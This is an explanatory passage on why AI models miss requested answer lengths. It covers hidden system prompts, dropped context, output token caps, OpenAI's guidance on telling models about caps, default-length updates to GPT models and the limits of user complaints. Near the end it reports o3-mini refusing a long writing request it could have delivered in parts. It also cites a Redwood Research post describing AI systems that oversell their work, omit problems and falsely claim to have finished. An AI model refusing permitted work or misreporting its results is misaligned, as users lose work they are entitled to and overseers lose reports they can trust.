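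ChatGPT users can face hidden instructions too. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Users can also choose a base style and tone in a menu, and may forget that they did. A very long conversation can exceed what the model can process. The software then drops part of it, tends to keep the newest and most relevant messages, and may not tell the user. A word limit from the first message could then disappear without any other instruction overriding it.

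### Why a token cap doesn't produce a shorter answer

Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can set a maximum number of output tokens. The software counts tokens as the model produces them and stops at the maximum, even mid-sentence. Unless the model's input mentions the cap, the model writes as it would without one.

Suppose a developer wants 100-word summaries and sets the cap at 133 tokens, about the average for that length. If the full summary would be 112 words, or about 149 tokens, the software cuts it off around the hundredth word. The fragment might have exactly 100 words and pass a word-count check. The cap doesn't lengthen a summary that would have ended at 90 words.

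A cap can also make a user's request impossible to meet. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who sets the maximum at 64 tokens, which is about 48 words. An ordinary 100-word answer would not fit within that limit.

OpenAI's remedy is to tell the model about any cap that differs from the default, so that it can plan. In another example, the cap is 1,024 tokens and the user wants changes throughout a file longer than that. The model should explain the limit, deliver the first part and offer to continue. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model runs out of tokens mid-message, refuses the task or shortens the file. To plan, the model must still estimate how many tokens its text will take, which can be harder than estimating the number of words.

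By the same standard, o3-mini failed when it refused to write 8,192 words, since it could have offered the text in parts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training led OpenAI's models to decline long requests. If so, this was probably a side effect, because OpenAI's written policy is that models should do the opposite.

### Default length as a product decision

Developers also change how much their models write when nobody sets a limit. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, includes two such changes in 2026. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. In October, it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users. On the Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when users reach their message limit.

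OpenAI evidently regards the usual length of some of its models' answers as a fault, so the idea that developers simply reward longer answers is out of date, at least for OpenAI. A model's usual length can still cause it to miss the length a user requests, but after an update like October's, its answers may be too short.

To test that pull, someone could have given both versions of GPT-6 the same requests for 50, 100 and 500 words before and after the October 29 update. If answers drift towards a habitual length, the updated version's answers should have become shorter even when the request named a number, while those from the version on the paid plans stayed the same. If the misses came only from losing count, the update probably wouldn't have changed them. The test would be imperfect because cutting flattery also removes words and OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

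### What complaints can show

User reports help find problems that benchmarks leave out. A benchmark with fixed prompts would miss the forum user's case, for example, which involved several retries and the wrong type of limit.

Complaints can't show how often models fail, because people rarely post about an answer that has the right length. If one failure in a thousand leads to a post, a hundred complaints could come from a model that fails on 1% of 10 million requests or from one that fails on half of 200,000. The number of complaints also rises when more people use the product or when an update draws attention to a fault.

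Many complaints also leave out what a reader would need to find the cause. After October 29, "GPT-6 ignored my word limit" could refer to either of two versions, depending on the user's plan. The user may have saved a style preference months earlier, or reached a message limit and been switched to a smaller model. Whether an answer exceeds the limit can also depend on how the user counts words. A useful report would include the full prompt and answer, the model and its settings, any saved instructions, the counting method and the attempts that succeeded.

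Users may also catch a model stating a false word count, which it may have miscounted or copied from the request. Some reports of unfinished work are harder to explain by miscounting. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. It reflects one researcher's experience and gives no rate, but the details of such a case can still be informative. For example, if a model writes seven numbered chapters out of a hundred and calls the book complete, the last heading already shows that 93 are missing.
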